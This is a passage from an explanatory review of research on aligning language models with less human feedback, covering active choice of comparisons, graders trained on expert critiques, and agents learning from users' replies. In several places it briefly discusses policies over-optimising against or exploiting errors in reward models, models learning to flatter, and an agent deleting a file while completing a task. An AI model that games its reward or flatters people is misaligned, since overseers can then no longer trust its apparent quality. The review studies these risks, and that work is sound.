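| Open question | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.143 |

The algorithm would ask about the open question, because either answer would contradict two of the heads and change them considerably. In the known tie, all the heads already predict that people will split evenly, so one more vote would add little. A rule that selected pairs only for having means near 50% would treat these two pairs almost alike.

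In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

All the heads share one backbone, so an error in the backbone could make them agree on a wrong prediction. The algorithm would then not ask a person for that comparison. Asghari and colleagues list modeling uncertainty beyond the heads as a possible improvement.

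### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. The prompts came from an internal Google collection and covered writing, coding, summarising, mathematics and other topics. A reward model trained on real human feedback simulated all the comparisons in the experiment. It scored both answers, and the researchers then drew the preferred one at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability. They built the simulator on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the one being trained, because human preferences may also be more complex than the model that has to learn them.

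The win rate is the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This more than tenfold reduction comes from the combination of online updates, the nudge, and the choice of pairs. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of it, because the online algorithm with random pairs also did much better than offline training.

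The online algorithm needs a tenth as many human judgements as offline training, but it generates about as many answers. It writes 32 answers per comparison, sixteen for the judged prompt and sixteen for an unjudged one, or 640,000 answers for 20,000 comparisons. Offline training writes roughly four per comparison, two for the person to judge and two for training the policy, or about 800,000 answers for 200,000 comparisons.

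The thousandfold gain in the paper's abstract is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate w after n comparisons with the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

with separate values of a and b for each algorithm. On these curves, information-directed exploration with 1 million comparisons equals offline training with 1 billion. The first number is five times the largest amount of data in the experiment, and the second is 5,000 times that amount.

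The projection is sensitive to r, the ratio of the two values of b, because the gain grows in proportion to n^(r−1). Going from a gain of 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million requires r to be about 2.2. With r = 1.8, the gain at a million would be only about 230, and with r = 2.6, about 5,200. The formula also assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison. If either levels off earlier, the projected gain is meaningless.

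Using one simulator for both labels and evaluation limits what even the measured result can show. The design resembles the "gold" reward model of Gao and colleagues. It can reveal when a policy exploits errors in the learned reward model, because the policy's score from the simulator then gets worse, but exploiting errors in the simulator itself would raise the win rate and look like improvement. Real reviewers also get tired and disagree with one another, which might hurt a method that picks the hardest comparisons more than one that picks at random.

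Asghari and colleagues describe efficient exploration as a cornerstone of the path to safe superintelligence, but they measured performance only by win rate. They did not test, for example, whether the trained model complied with harmful requests or learned to flatter. A developer could use the judgements that efficient exploration saves for such tests. A policy that improves faster per judgement might also show more bad behaviour between judgements, and the experiment doesn't address this. Other groups would find the result hard to reproduce exactly, because the prompts are internal and the paper deliberately leaves out some details of the algorithms.

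### Whether more comparisons, or better ones, help

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier active-learning methods reduced the data needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. They also cite Hou and colleagues as finding that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains, but the original result is more specific. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for training the policy against a fixed reward model. The reward kept rising, but performance in mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. More data for the reward model did help. With 40 solutions per question, its ability to pick the best of several answers improved almost linearly as the researchers added mathematics questions. New questions helped more than additional solutions to old ones.

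The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. A policy may stop improving because it has learned all it can from its reward model, and the DeepMind algorithm keeps improving the reward model. Hou and colleagues also found that, with the same reward model, RLHF improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4 percentage points on reasoning tasks but a 200-billion-parameter one by only 1.9. The tenfold saving comes from a 9-billion-parameter model, so it may not hold at the scale of today's leading systems.

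Other experiments cast doubt on uncertainty as the right criterion. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer the same prompts and compared several ways of choosing a pair of answers for a language-model judge. They used the resulting choices to train a reward model and, separately, to train a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model on test scores between 0 and 1.

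| Choice of pair | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's answer against a small one's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain pair was clearly worse than choosing pairs at random for the policy, and no better for the reward model. Asking about pairs with a large expected difference in quality worked well for both. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones.

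Uncertain pairs may have worked better at DeepMind because the algorithm there can use different pairs to train the reward model and the policy. In DPO, the policy learns from the same pair that a person judges, and two answers of similar quality give it a weak and noisy signal. Asghari and colleagues asked people about the uncertain pairs but also trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The most useful pair for training a reward model may not be the most useful one for training a policy.

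Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. Their selection rule picked prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large difference in estimated reward. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on helpfulness, instruction following and harmlessness. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and updating took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern model's own answers are already varied enough for a random pair to be informative. They tested only one selection rule, which did not use an ensemble.

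Their harmlessness experiments also show that win rates can be misleading. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Active selection reduced this problem in the most fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one judge specialised in safety, the model's accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average under random selection, with huge variation between runs, but did not change under active selection. The effect was much smaller in the stronger models.

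Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, apply uncertainty to an earlier decision, namely whether a prompt needs an outside judgement at all. For each prompt the policy writes twenty answers, and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the best one. The algorithm measures their disagreement by the entropy of the votes:

VE = − Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of votes for answer j. If all members vote for the same answer, VE is zero. If they split evenly between two, it is about 0.69. An automatic threshold divides each batch into prompts with high and low disagreement. The judge labels the high-disagreement prompts, and the ensemble labels the rest. The ensemble's labels are used to train only the policy, because training the ensemble on its own guesses would gradually corrupt it.

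On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, *AERO* used 31,500 judgements, compared with 64,000 for ordinary online DPO, and scored 15.3% against 12.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test with an independent language-model judge. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it also needed about half as many judgements and scored higher, although that was a single run. When the researchers instead chose the same share of prompts for judging at random, the win rate was lower at every budget, so the disagreement signal accounts for part of the saving. A reward model again stood in for people, and this one always gave the same verdict on the same pair. Needing about half as many judgements is roughly a twofold saving, which is closer to the older range of twofold to fivefold than to tenfold.

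### From single answers to agent episodes

All these experiments used single answers to written prompts. Asghari and colleagues name agents as a direction for future work and mention the difficulty that an action's consequences may appear much later. If the tenfold saving carried over to agents, it would reduce 200,000 comparisons to 20,000. At the earlier estimate of 20 minutes per comparison, that would cut the work from about 67,000 hours to about 6,700, which is still nearly four years for one person.

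With an agent, the 640,000 answers would also become 640,000 episodes. For each question put to a person, the agent would have to attempt a task sixteen times before anyone saw the result, and with live tools each attempt could do damage. Because the ensemble only chooses among attempts that have already happened, it doesn't encourage the agent to try stranger actions, but it doesn't prevent harmful ones either.

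Uncertainty is harder to estimate for an episode than for a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most current methods cover only the final answer, whereas an agent needs an estimate for the whole sequence of actions and observations. An agent may be confident in its last message even if it guessed at an earlier step.

No work from 2026 appears to use a reward model's uncertainty to decide which agent episodes people should compare, though several papers come close. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a language model compares the tool an agent used with a plausible alternative by predicting how each attempt would continue. The method discards low-confidence pairs, which an active learner might instead send to a person. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) measures an agent's uncertainty at each step to study when to steer it during a task. *Clarify the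 User or Verify the World?* (2026) trains an agent to decide when to ask the user questions that help it complete the current task.

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses uncertainty to guide agents over several steps, but without human judgements. One language model keeps a written summary of what the agent has learned about its environment and what remains uncertain. A second model draws a plausible hypothesis from the summary, and a third acts as if the hypothesis were true. In the word game Wordle, for example, the hypothesis is a possible target word. After each episode, the first model revises the summary to reflect what happened. The rewards come from the environment, and the models' weights never change. In environments with random outcomes, performance eventually deteriorated as the number of possible situations and actions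 grew.

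## Turning an expert's written comments into an automatic grader

A person who picks the better of two stories usually knows what is wrong with the worse one, but a comparison records only the choice. If the person writes down their reasons, a language model can learn to apply them to other stories. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used such comments to improve an automatic grader, which then scored the many outputs the expert never saw. Their better method needed only a third to a tenth as many expert gradings to train models to the same quality as when the expert graded every output.

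The method is meant for tasks that an expert can judge well but slowly. Much other work on scalable oversight deals with outputs that are too hard for anyone to judge.

### The training loop

The grader is itself a language model. It reads an output, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 100, which serves as the reward. Researchers call this a generative reward model. It is still a proxy reward, so a policy that trains against it for long enough will over-optimise. Ye and Benton therefore alternate between training and fresh comments:

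1. Train the policy against the current grader.
2. Stop when true quality, as the expert judges it, starts to fall.
3. Have the expert comment on new outputs from the current policy.
4. Update the grader with these comments and continue training.

Suppose the grader gives higher scores to stories with vivid description. After a few hundred updates, the policy might be filling its stories with adjectives. The expert didn't mention this in the first comments, because the early stories didn't have the problem, but will in the next batch.

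In the experiments, a stronger language model took the expert's place. In the first setting, Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word stories from short topic suggestions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 commented on them. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, received proposals for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. For each proposal, it wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which should take a researcher about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans on a scale where 50 represents a median alignment researcher's work. In each setting, the automatic grader started as a copy of the model being trained.

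### How much of the possible gain a method recovers

Ye and Benton report results as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (score after training − starting score) / (ceiling − starting score)

The ceiling is the score of a model trained directly on the expert's scores. It was 39 points above the starting score for stories and 18 points above it for research plans. If the untrained model's stories score 40 on average (an invented figure), the ceiling is 79, and a method that reaches 54 has recovered 14 of the 39 points, or about 36% of the gap. For research plans, 36% of the gap is only about 6 points.

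The measure comes from 2023 work by Burns and colleagues on strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that their starting point was the weak model's performance and their ceiling was the performance of a strong model trained on correct labels.

Reaching the ceiling took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings. Further training made the outputs repetitive, so the researchers chose the end point by hand. A PGR of 100% therefore means matching the performance of that run, and a better run might exist.

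The simplest baseline was to give the untuned grader the expert's grading instructions and train against it, with the expert checking now and then whether quality had started to fall. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans.

### Rewriting the instructions instead of the weights

Another baseline improves the model's prompt, the written instructions it receives with each task, without changing the model's weights. Ye and Benton used the version that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) developed in *GEPA*. The model attempts a few tasks, then a language model reads the attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, and proposes a revised prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

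The next revision starts from a prompt drawn at random from those that score best on at least one validation task, favoring prompts that lead on many. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one strategy. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 for always revising the best prompt so far.

One task was to write a search query for a second document needed to answer a question. The original prompt gave almost no guidance, while the improved one included advice such as searching for the wider region if the first document gives the population of only one parish.

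Across six tasks, including mathematics and instruction following, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 with about 3,900 episodes per task. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9 with 24,000 episodes, although it outperformed GEPA on competition mathematics. GEPA used most of its episodes to test candidate prompts, and only 79 to 737 training episodes to find its best ones.

The same approach did much worse in Ye and Benton's settings. With budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert gradings, it recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans. They concluded that the best performance requires changing the weights. A likely reason for the difference is that many of GEPA's tasks depend on a trick that fits in a sentence, whereas a small model may be unable to write a story even after reading a good description of one.

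### Updating the grader through its prompt

Ye and Benton's first method trains the policy's weights but changes only the grader's prompt. The expert model reads ten outputs, together with its own gradings and the weak grader's, and writes a rubric that lists criteria and explains how to score each one. The rubric focuses on what the weak grader tends to miss. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics this way, kept the three that agreed best with the expert, and used them together as the grader.

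Agreement here means agreement about relative quality. The policy writes several stories on each topic, and a story's advantage A is how far its score is above the average for that topic. If an update changes each story's probability in proportion to the grader's advantage, the expert's average score J changes by approximately

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R(expert) · A(grader)]

where R(expert) is the expert's score, η is the size of the update, and E is an average over topics and stories. Training should therefore improve true quality as long as the grader and the expert tend to favour the same stories. The researchers measured this with

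ρ = E over topics [ corr(A(expert), A(grader)) ]

where corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship.

A higher ρ was useful for choosing between similar graders, but a positive ρ did not guarantee progress. A related estimate, computed during training, mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can drop much more suddenly than it rises, for instance when a policy becomes incoherent or writes far too much.

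With four rounds of rubrics, Qwen recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories. This took about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training, but performance hardly improved after the first update. For Haiku's plans, three rounds also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer gradings. But the untuned grader had recovered 39%, so the rubrics didn't help there.

Another approach was to put five of the expert's complete gradings into the grader's prompt as examples. The policy over-optimised against these graders faster than against rubrics. Giving each story topic its own examples worked better and recovered around 35%, but it required about 5,000 gradings and did not help with the research plans.

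Only a small part of the expert's work went into writing rubrics. Each rubric for stories drew on ten graded stories, while choosing among rubrics required 800, sixteen on each of 50 topics. Each check for over-optimisation, made after every 50 training updates, required another 100. The policy wrote 64 stories per update, so each check covered about 3% of the 3,200 stories written since the last one. Ye and Benton found that measuring ρ reliably takes roughly 1,000 gradings. Reducing the number of gradings needed to detect falling quality would therefore save more expert time than reducing the number needed to write rubrics.

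Choosing the ten examples carefully did not help either. The researchers compared three rules:

- picking outputs at random
- picking those on which the weak grader's repeated scores varied most
- picking those on which its advantage differed most from the expert's

None of the three rules produced rubrics that agreed better with the expert. Two rubrics written from the same examples differed more from each other than the three rules' averages did. The last rule could not have saved much expert time anyway, because the expert has to grade every candidate before anyone can measure the disagreement.

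This result is consistent with the gains Asghari and colleagues got by selecting uncertain pairs, because Ye and Benton selected only a handful of texts for a prompt and did not test selection for fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning the grader on the full comments

The second method changes the grader's weights. The researchers fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's full grading text, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself. They then collected gradings of the policy's latest outputs at fixed intervals and fine-tuned the grader again. These graders were more robust, so the researchers no longer needed to check for over-optimisation to decide when to update them.

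| Setting | Gradings at the start | Gradings per later round | Policy updates per round | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Qwen, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Qwen, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Haiku, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Haiku, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

Qwen closed the whole gap with 3 times fewer gradings than direct training on the expert's scores, and about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. Haiku closed the whole gap with 10 times fewer. The Qwen runs that fell short did so mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which different settings might have prevented.

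Fine-tuning needs a large first batch of gradings, because training Qwen on only a few made it agree with the expert less than before. Of the two methods, only prompting could therefore work with a few hundred comments, and most of its gain came from a model that was already somewhat good at grading.

Another test shows why later comments matter. The researchers trained a new policy from scratch with each of the graders from three successive rounds. All three graders agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories. After several hundred updates, the later graders agreed better, and policies trained with them reached the ceiling. The first grader had learned only from the untrained model's stories, and the policy trained with it did not reach the ceiling.

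Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the heavy schedule. Each new batch restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against the grader within 200 updates every time.

The opposite experiment used comments without scores. The researchers showed Qwen the expert's comments while it graded, discarded any gradings that mentioned the comments, and fine-tuned it to produce the remaining gradings without seeing the comments. With the ultra-light amount of data, this recovered about 80%, as much as training on full texts, so an expert may not need to give scores.

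The scores-only test does not quite isolate the value of the expert's words, because the scores-only grader also skipped the critique that the other graders wrote before scoring. Some of the other graders' robustness may come from that reasoning.

### Why a comment can teach more than a score

A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits. In a comment, an expert can also say where the mistake is and how to fix it. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this can help in a simple model.

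In one of their examples, a learner has to find a correct chain of L reasoning steps, with m options at each step. The table shows how the difficulty of learning grows with L and m, leaving out constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty | With L = 10 and m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is correct | mᴸ | About 9.8 million |
| Where the first mistake is | m · L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 10 |
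| The whole correct chain | 1 | 1 |

A learner that receives only a verdict on the whole chain may have to try every combination of steps. If the feedback identifies the first mistake, the learner can keep the earlier steps and try other options for that one step. A comment that identifies the faulty tool call in an agent's episode solves the credit assignment problem in the same way.

The general theory describes a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and receives written feedback but never sees its reward. The learner considers many hypotheses about its situation, such as different descriptions of what a user likes. Xu and colleagues assume that one of these hypotheses is correct and that:

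- the learner can work out which rewards each hypothesis predicts
- it can check how well a hypothesis fits the feedback it has received
- the feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits it at least as well on average as any other

The transfer eluder dimension, d, measures difficulty. Roughly, d is the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain, meaning that two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but predict clearly different rewards for this one. Informative feedback rules out hypotheses quickly, which makes d small.

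Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that fit the feedback badly. If all the remaining ones agree on a best action, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis predicts. Its regret, the total reward lost over T attempts compared with always taking the best action, is at most of the order of

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

where N is the number of hypotheses that are meaningfully different, and logarithmic factors in T are left out. The average loss per attempt shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many attempts. With a more specific way of checking hypotheses, the regret grows only as √T, and four times as many attempts are enough.

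Xu and colleagues also proved that learning from feedback is no harder than learning from rewards, provided the feedback lets the learner distinguish any hypotheses that predict different rewards. The guarantee assumes unbiased feedback, so it may not apply if an expert consistently praises the wrong thing.

The theory covers single decisions, where one action does not change the situation for the next. The measure d can also overstate a task's difficulty. If the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards, d can be infinite even though the task is trivial. The results concern a learner that uses the feedback directly, so they make it plausible that Ye and Benton's graders benefited from comments but do not prove it.

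### Results with comments from people

Researchers had trained models on people's comments before, mostly using each comment to correct one answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had people comment on a model's summaries of Reddit posts. A language model wrote 20 revised versions of each summary, and the researchers selected the one whose meaning was closest to the comment. They then trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to produce the selected summaries directly. Using only 100 comments, this method produced summaries that evaluators preferred to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time.

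*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), a larger study by much the same group, did not reproduce the result with 100 comments. It used comments from hired annotators, and the model trained on 100 of them did worse than the model that wrote the initial summaries. The annotators' comments were more varied than those in the first study, which the researchers wrote themselves and which often stated what the summary should contain.

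After training on 5,000 comments, the model produced summaries that evaluators preferred to human ones 31% of the time. This time the human summaries were much better because the annotators had written them for the study. The group also trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model. This beat training on comments at every amount of data, though it took much more computing per summary. Combining the two methods raised the preference rate to 51%, so comments and comparisons seem to provide partly different information.

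*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to short programs and kept only the corrected versions that passed unit tests. With 122 human comments, the share of test problems a model solved on its first attempt rose from 26% to 36%. When an older OpenAI model wrote the comments and corrections, the share was only 19 to 25%. Some of its comments were irrelevant or described faulty code as correct. Today's models would probably do better, and Chen and colleagues expected the difference between human and model feedback to shrink.

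Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each program, including writing a corrected version, and earned 23 dollars per program. At that rate, the 3,000 gradings that Ye and Benton's lightest schedules need at the start would take 1,350 hours and cost 69,000 dollars. Experts in a specialised field would charge more, but ordinary users often correct an agent for free while working with it.

Training a grader makes better use of an expert's comments than correcting single answers does. Two other projects also train graders on critiques written by people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which describes good human critiques as difficult and expensive to collect, rewards its grader for writing critiques similar to human ones. The similarity measure was right about 86% of the time, and its errors made training unstable until the researchers also took the outcome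 into account. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts general criteria from human critiques and applies them to the larger supply of data that records only which answer people preferred. It reports consistent improvements on seven tests of reward models.

### What changes when the output is an agent's episode

The expert in Ye and Benton's experiments was probably more consistent than a person would be. Its repeated scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 to 5 points. In the second setting, all the models came from Anthropic, which may have made it easier for the grader to learn the expert's taste. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data differed noticeably.

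Both tasks produced a single text that the expert could read in full. An agent's episode is a long record, and the grader would have to find the important step in it. The earlier *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024) trained small models to identify desirable behaviour in three instruction-following tests, then trained agents to imitate that behaviour. The feedback models also helped agents adapt to new environments, but the project left reinforcement learning with such feedback for later.

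Ye and Benton measured the quality of stories and plans, not safety. An expert could write that an agent completed its task but deleted a file along the way, a detail that a single score might hide. The experiments do not test whether a grader would learn to detect such details in new episodes.

The stopping rule in the prompting method is also riskier for an agent, because it detects a problem only after the expert's score has fallen. By then the story-writing policy could have produced 3,200 more texts, and an agent could have done lasting damage over the same number of episodes.

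## Learning from users' replies and tool results

When an agent changes the wrong column of a spreadsheet, its user will usually say so and ask for the right one. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains an agent on such replies while people are using it. The system works with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer.

The system learns from what follows an action. After a message to the user, this is usually the user's reply. After a tool call, it is the tool's output, such as a test result or an error message. Normal use produces these signals, so nobody has to grade anything separately.

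### A score and a hint

The agent's model runs on a server that records each output and what came next. Another language model, the judge, reads both and extracts up to two signals.

The evaluative signal measures how good the action was. The judge gives +1 if the task moved on as expected, −1 if the user asked for a change or the tool returned an error, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. It can vote several times, in which case the majority counts. The resulting score r applies equally to every token of the output, and training minimises this loss for each token:

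L(score) = max[ −r · ρ, −r · clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) ]

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, and clip keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.28. A score of +1 makes the output more likely and −1 makes it less likely, but once a token's probability has risen by 28% or fallen by 20%, moving it further in that direction doesn't improve the objective.

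The directive signal describes how the action should have differed. The judge decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction and, if so, condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. "Thanks, looks good" yields a score but no hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates how likely the same model would have been to choose each token if it had known the hint beforehand. Training then moves the model without the hint towards the model with it:

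A(v) = w(v) · clip( log π(v | s, h) − log π(v | s), −1, 1 )

L(hint) = Σ max[ −A(v) · ρ(v), −A(v) · clip(ρ(v), 0.8, 1.28) ]

In these formulas, s is the conversation so far and h is the hint. The sum runs over the agent's four most likely tokens v at that point, and w(v) is the probability of v divided by the total probability of all four. If the hint makes a token more likely, A(v) is positive and training raises its probability. The full loss is L(score) + L(hint).

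### One correction, from reply to weights

Suppose a user asks an agent to update the deadline in a project plan. The agent writes a new paragraph without opening the file, and the user replies that it should have checked the file first. The judge gives a score of −1 and writes the hint "Read the file before proposing a change." The table shows what happens at the agent's first move. The probabilities are invented, and each move is treated as a single token.

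| First move | Probability | Probability with the hint | Log ratio after clipping | A(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the paragraph | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.70 |
| Read the file | 0.15 | 0.75 | +1 | +0.15 |
| Ask a question | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| List the folder | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The score adds another −1 to the move the agent made, for a total of −1.70. It also adds −1 to every later token of the reply, including those that were fine. Only the hint pushes the agent toward reading the file. After collecting 16 such samples, the system updates the weights, and the updated model answers the user's next request.

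Reading the file gets a small push because the agent rarely considered it, and a move outside the top four would get no direct push. Limiting these pushes keeps training stable. In an experiment that didn't clip log ratios, the agent's answers grew until half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth with clipping. The judge also writes up to three versions of a hint, and the system uses the one that changes the agent's list of most likely tokens the least.

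The correction is less useful if the agent has already edited the file with a tool. The tool then returns a success message, which the judge is instructed to score positively. The user complains after the agent reports the change in a later message, so the −1 and the hint apply to that message rather than to the edit. Wang and colleagues describe no way to trace a complaint back to the action that caused it.

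### About ten sessions to learn a preference

In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3-32B played three users who worked on school mathematics problems. A student wanted answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly ones. The agent and the judge were both copies of Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The researchers counted the sessions it took until the agent's first reply met a user's preference, before the user mentioned it, three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five runs.

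| Method | Sessions, three users sharing an agent | Sessions, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Mem0 and Cognee store notes about the user and add them to the prompt, without changing any weights. For an agent with a single user, they worked about as well as training, and for the student they were faster. Training did better only when the three users shared an agent. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the three users' preferences are related. It may also be because three users together supply about three times as many samples per session.

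The preferences were matters of style that a user can check at a glance, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an agent would learn to avoid subtle mistakes. A larger agent, with 32 billion parameters, took slightly longer to learn, about 12 sessions. When hints were chosen at random, it took 16 sessions, which was no better than learning from scores alone.

The team also used the judge's step-by-step scores in more conventional training, adding them to a reward for the final result. On competition mathematics with tools, the success rate was 25%, compared with 19% when only the final result was rewarded. On on-screen computer tasks, it was 33% compared with 31%, measured on the tasks the agent had trained on.

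### Written lessons and finished work

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, also use a model with extra text in its prompt to teach the same model without it. Instead of a hint about one reply, the extra text is a list of lessons from many episodes. The model attempts a task, reads the record of what happened, and writes down one or two general rules. After 25 or 50 episodes, for example, it has a list e, which training then transfers into the weights by minimising

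L = E[ average over tokens of KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | e, x) ) ]

where x is the episode so far and π₀ is the model as it was before this round of training. The method needs no reward and no judge. The improved model then plays again and writes new lessons.

The researchers tested it on two text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters won 7% of games at first, 24% with its own lessons in the prompt, and 31% after training on them. Training on lessons written by a larger model raised this to only 23%, perhaps because the smaller model couldn't carry out the larger one's strategies. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on lessons raised the success rate to 21%, while training on raw records of play left it almost unchanged at 8%.

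Each round used 1,280 or 6,400 games, far more episodes than one person's assistant would produce in months. The games involved no human users and always reported accurately whether a move had worked. Nobody checked the lessons before training, so training would have put any false rules into the weights too.

Real people supplied the feedback in Dong, Liang and colleagues' *Echo* (2026), which learns from the code that programmers end up with. As a programmer types, the model suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts it, edits it or writes something else. The system waits until the programmer has moved on, extracts the code that remains at that spot, and trains the model to suggest it straight away:

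L = − Σ log P(final code | code before the cursor, code after the cursor)

A language model first trims the final code to the part the programmer needed at that moment. Filters then remove samples with errors, passwords, personal data or malicious patterns. Some samples teach the model being trained to suggest nothing, but too many of these made it overly reluctant to help.

With 50,000 samples from developers at Tencent Cloud, the share of code suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among outside users, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The tool had more than 10,000 daily users who each made about 273 requests a day, so the samples amounted to less than 2% of one day's requests. The model had 6.7 billion parameters and wrote single suggestions, and the researchers leave multi-step agents for future work. Acceptance is also only a proxy for code quality, since a programmer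 may accept code with a bug that nobody notices until later.

### When learning from reactions decays

These experiments covered at most a few rounds of training or a few months of development. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small agents for up to a simulated year. Each agent attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", mostly with a 0.6-billion-parameter model in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

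Agents that learned from the true outcome rose from about 13 to 62 points out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Agents that judged their own work reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by day 14. Also giving them the user's reaction didn't help. Over a year, agents of this kind peaked at 52 and ended at 5, below where they had started.

The agents mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, so a collapse meant they stopped buying. Subtler skills might behave differently.

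Kongsilp then used a separate model with fixed weights to judge success from the users' reactions. This worked fairly well while the simulated users reacted plainly. When they became as polite as real customers, three out of five agents collapsed after the first night. Each of those three had learned from one, two or three failures for which a user had thanked it. In one case, the agent had bought nothing, but the user thanked it warmly for trying and left.

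An improved reader checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. It mistook 1% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 16%. For two weeks, four out of five agents trained with this reader scored close to those trained on the true outcome, but by day 60 they had fallen from 53–60 points to 9–22. Few reactions were clear enough to use, so these agents received about two lessons a day instead of twenty. Kongsilp did not establish whether this shortage caused the decline.

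Even a correctly read reaction can mislead if the user can't see the result. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer has no access to the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it although it had failed to do so. The reader interpreted such thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Training on the accepted conversations lowered the success rate of agents with 1.7 billion parameters from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered it, to 13%, possibly because most of the training came from airline tasks and the agents lost skill elsewhere.

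### Who vouches for a correction

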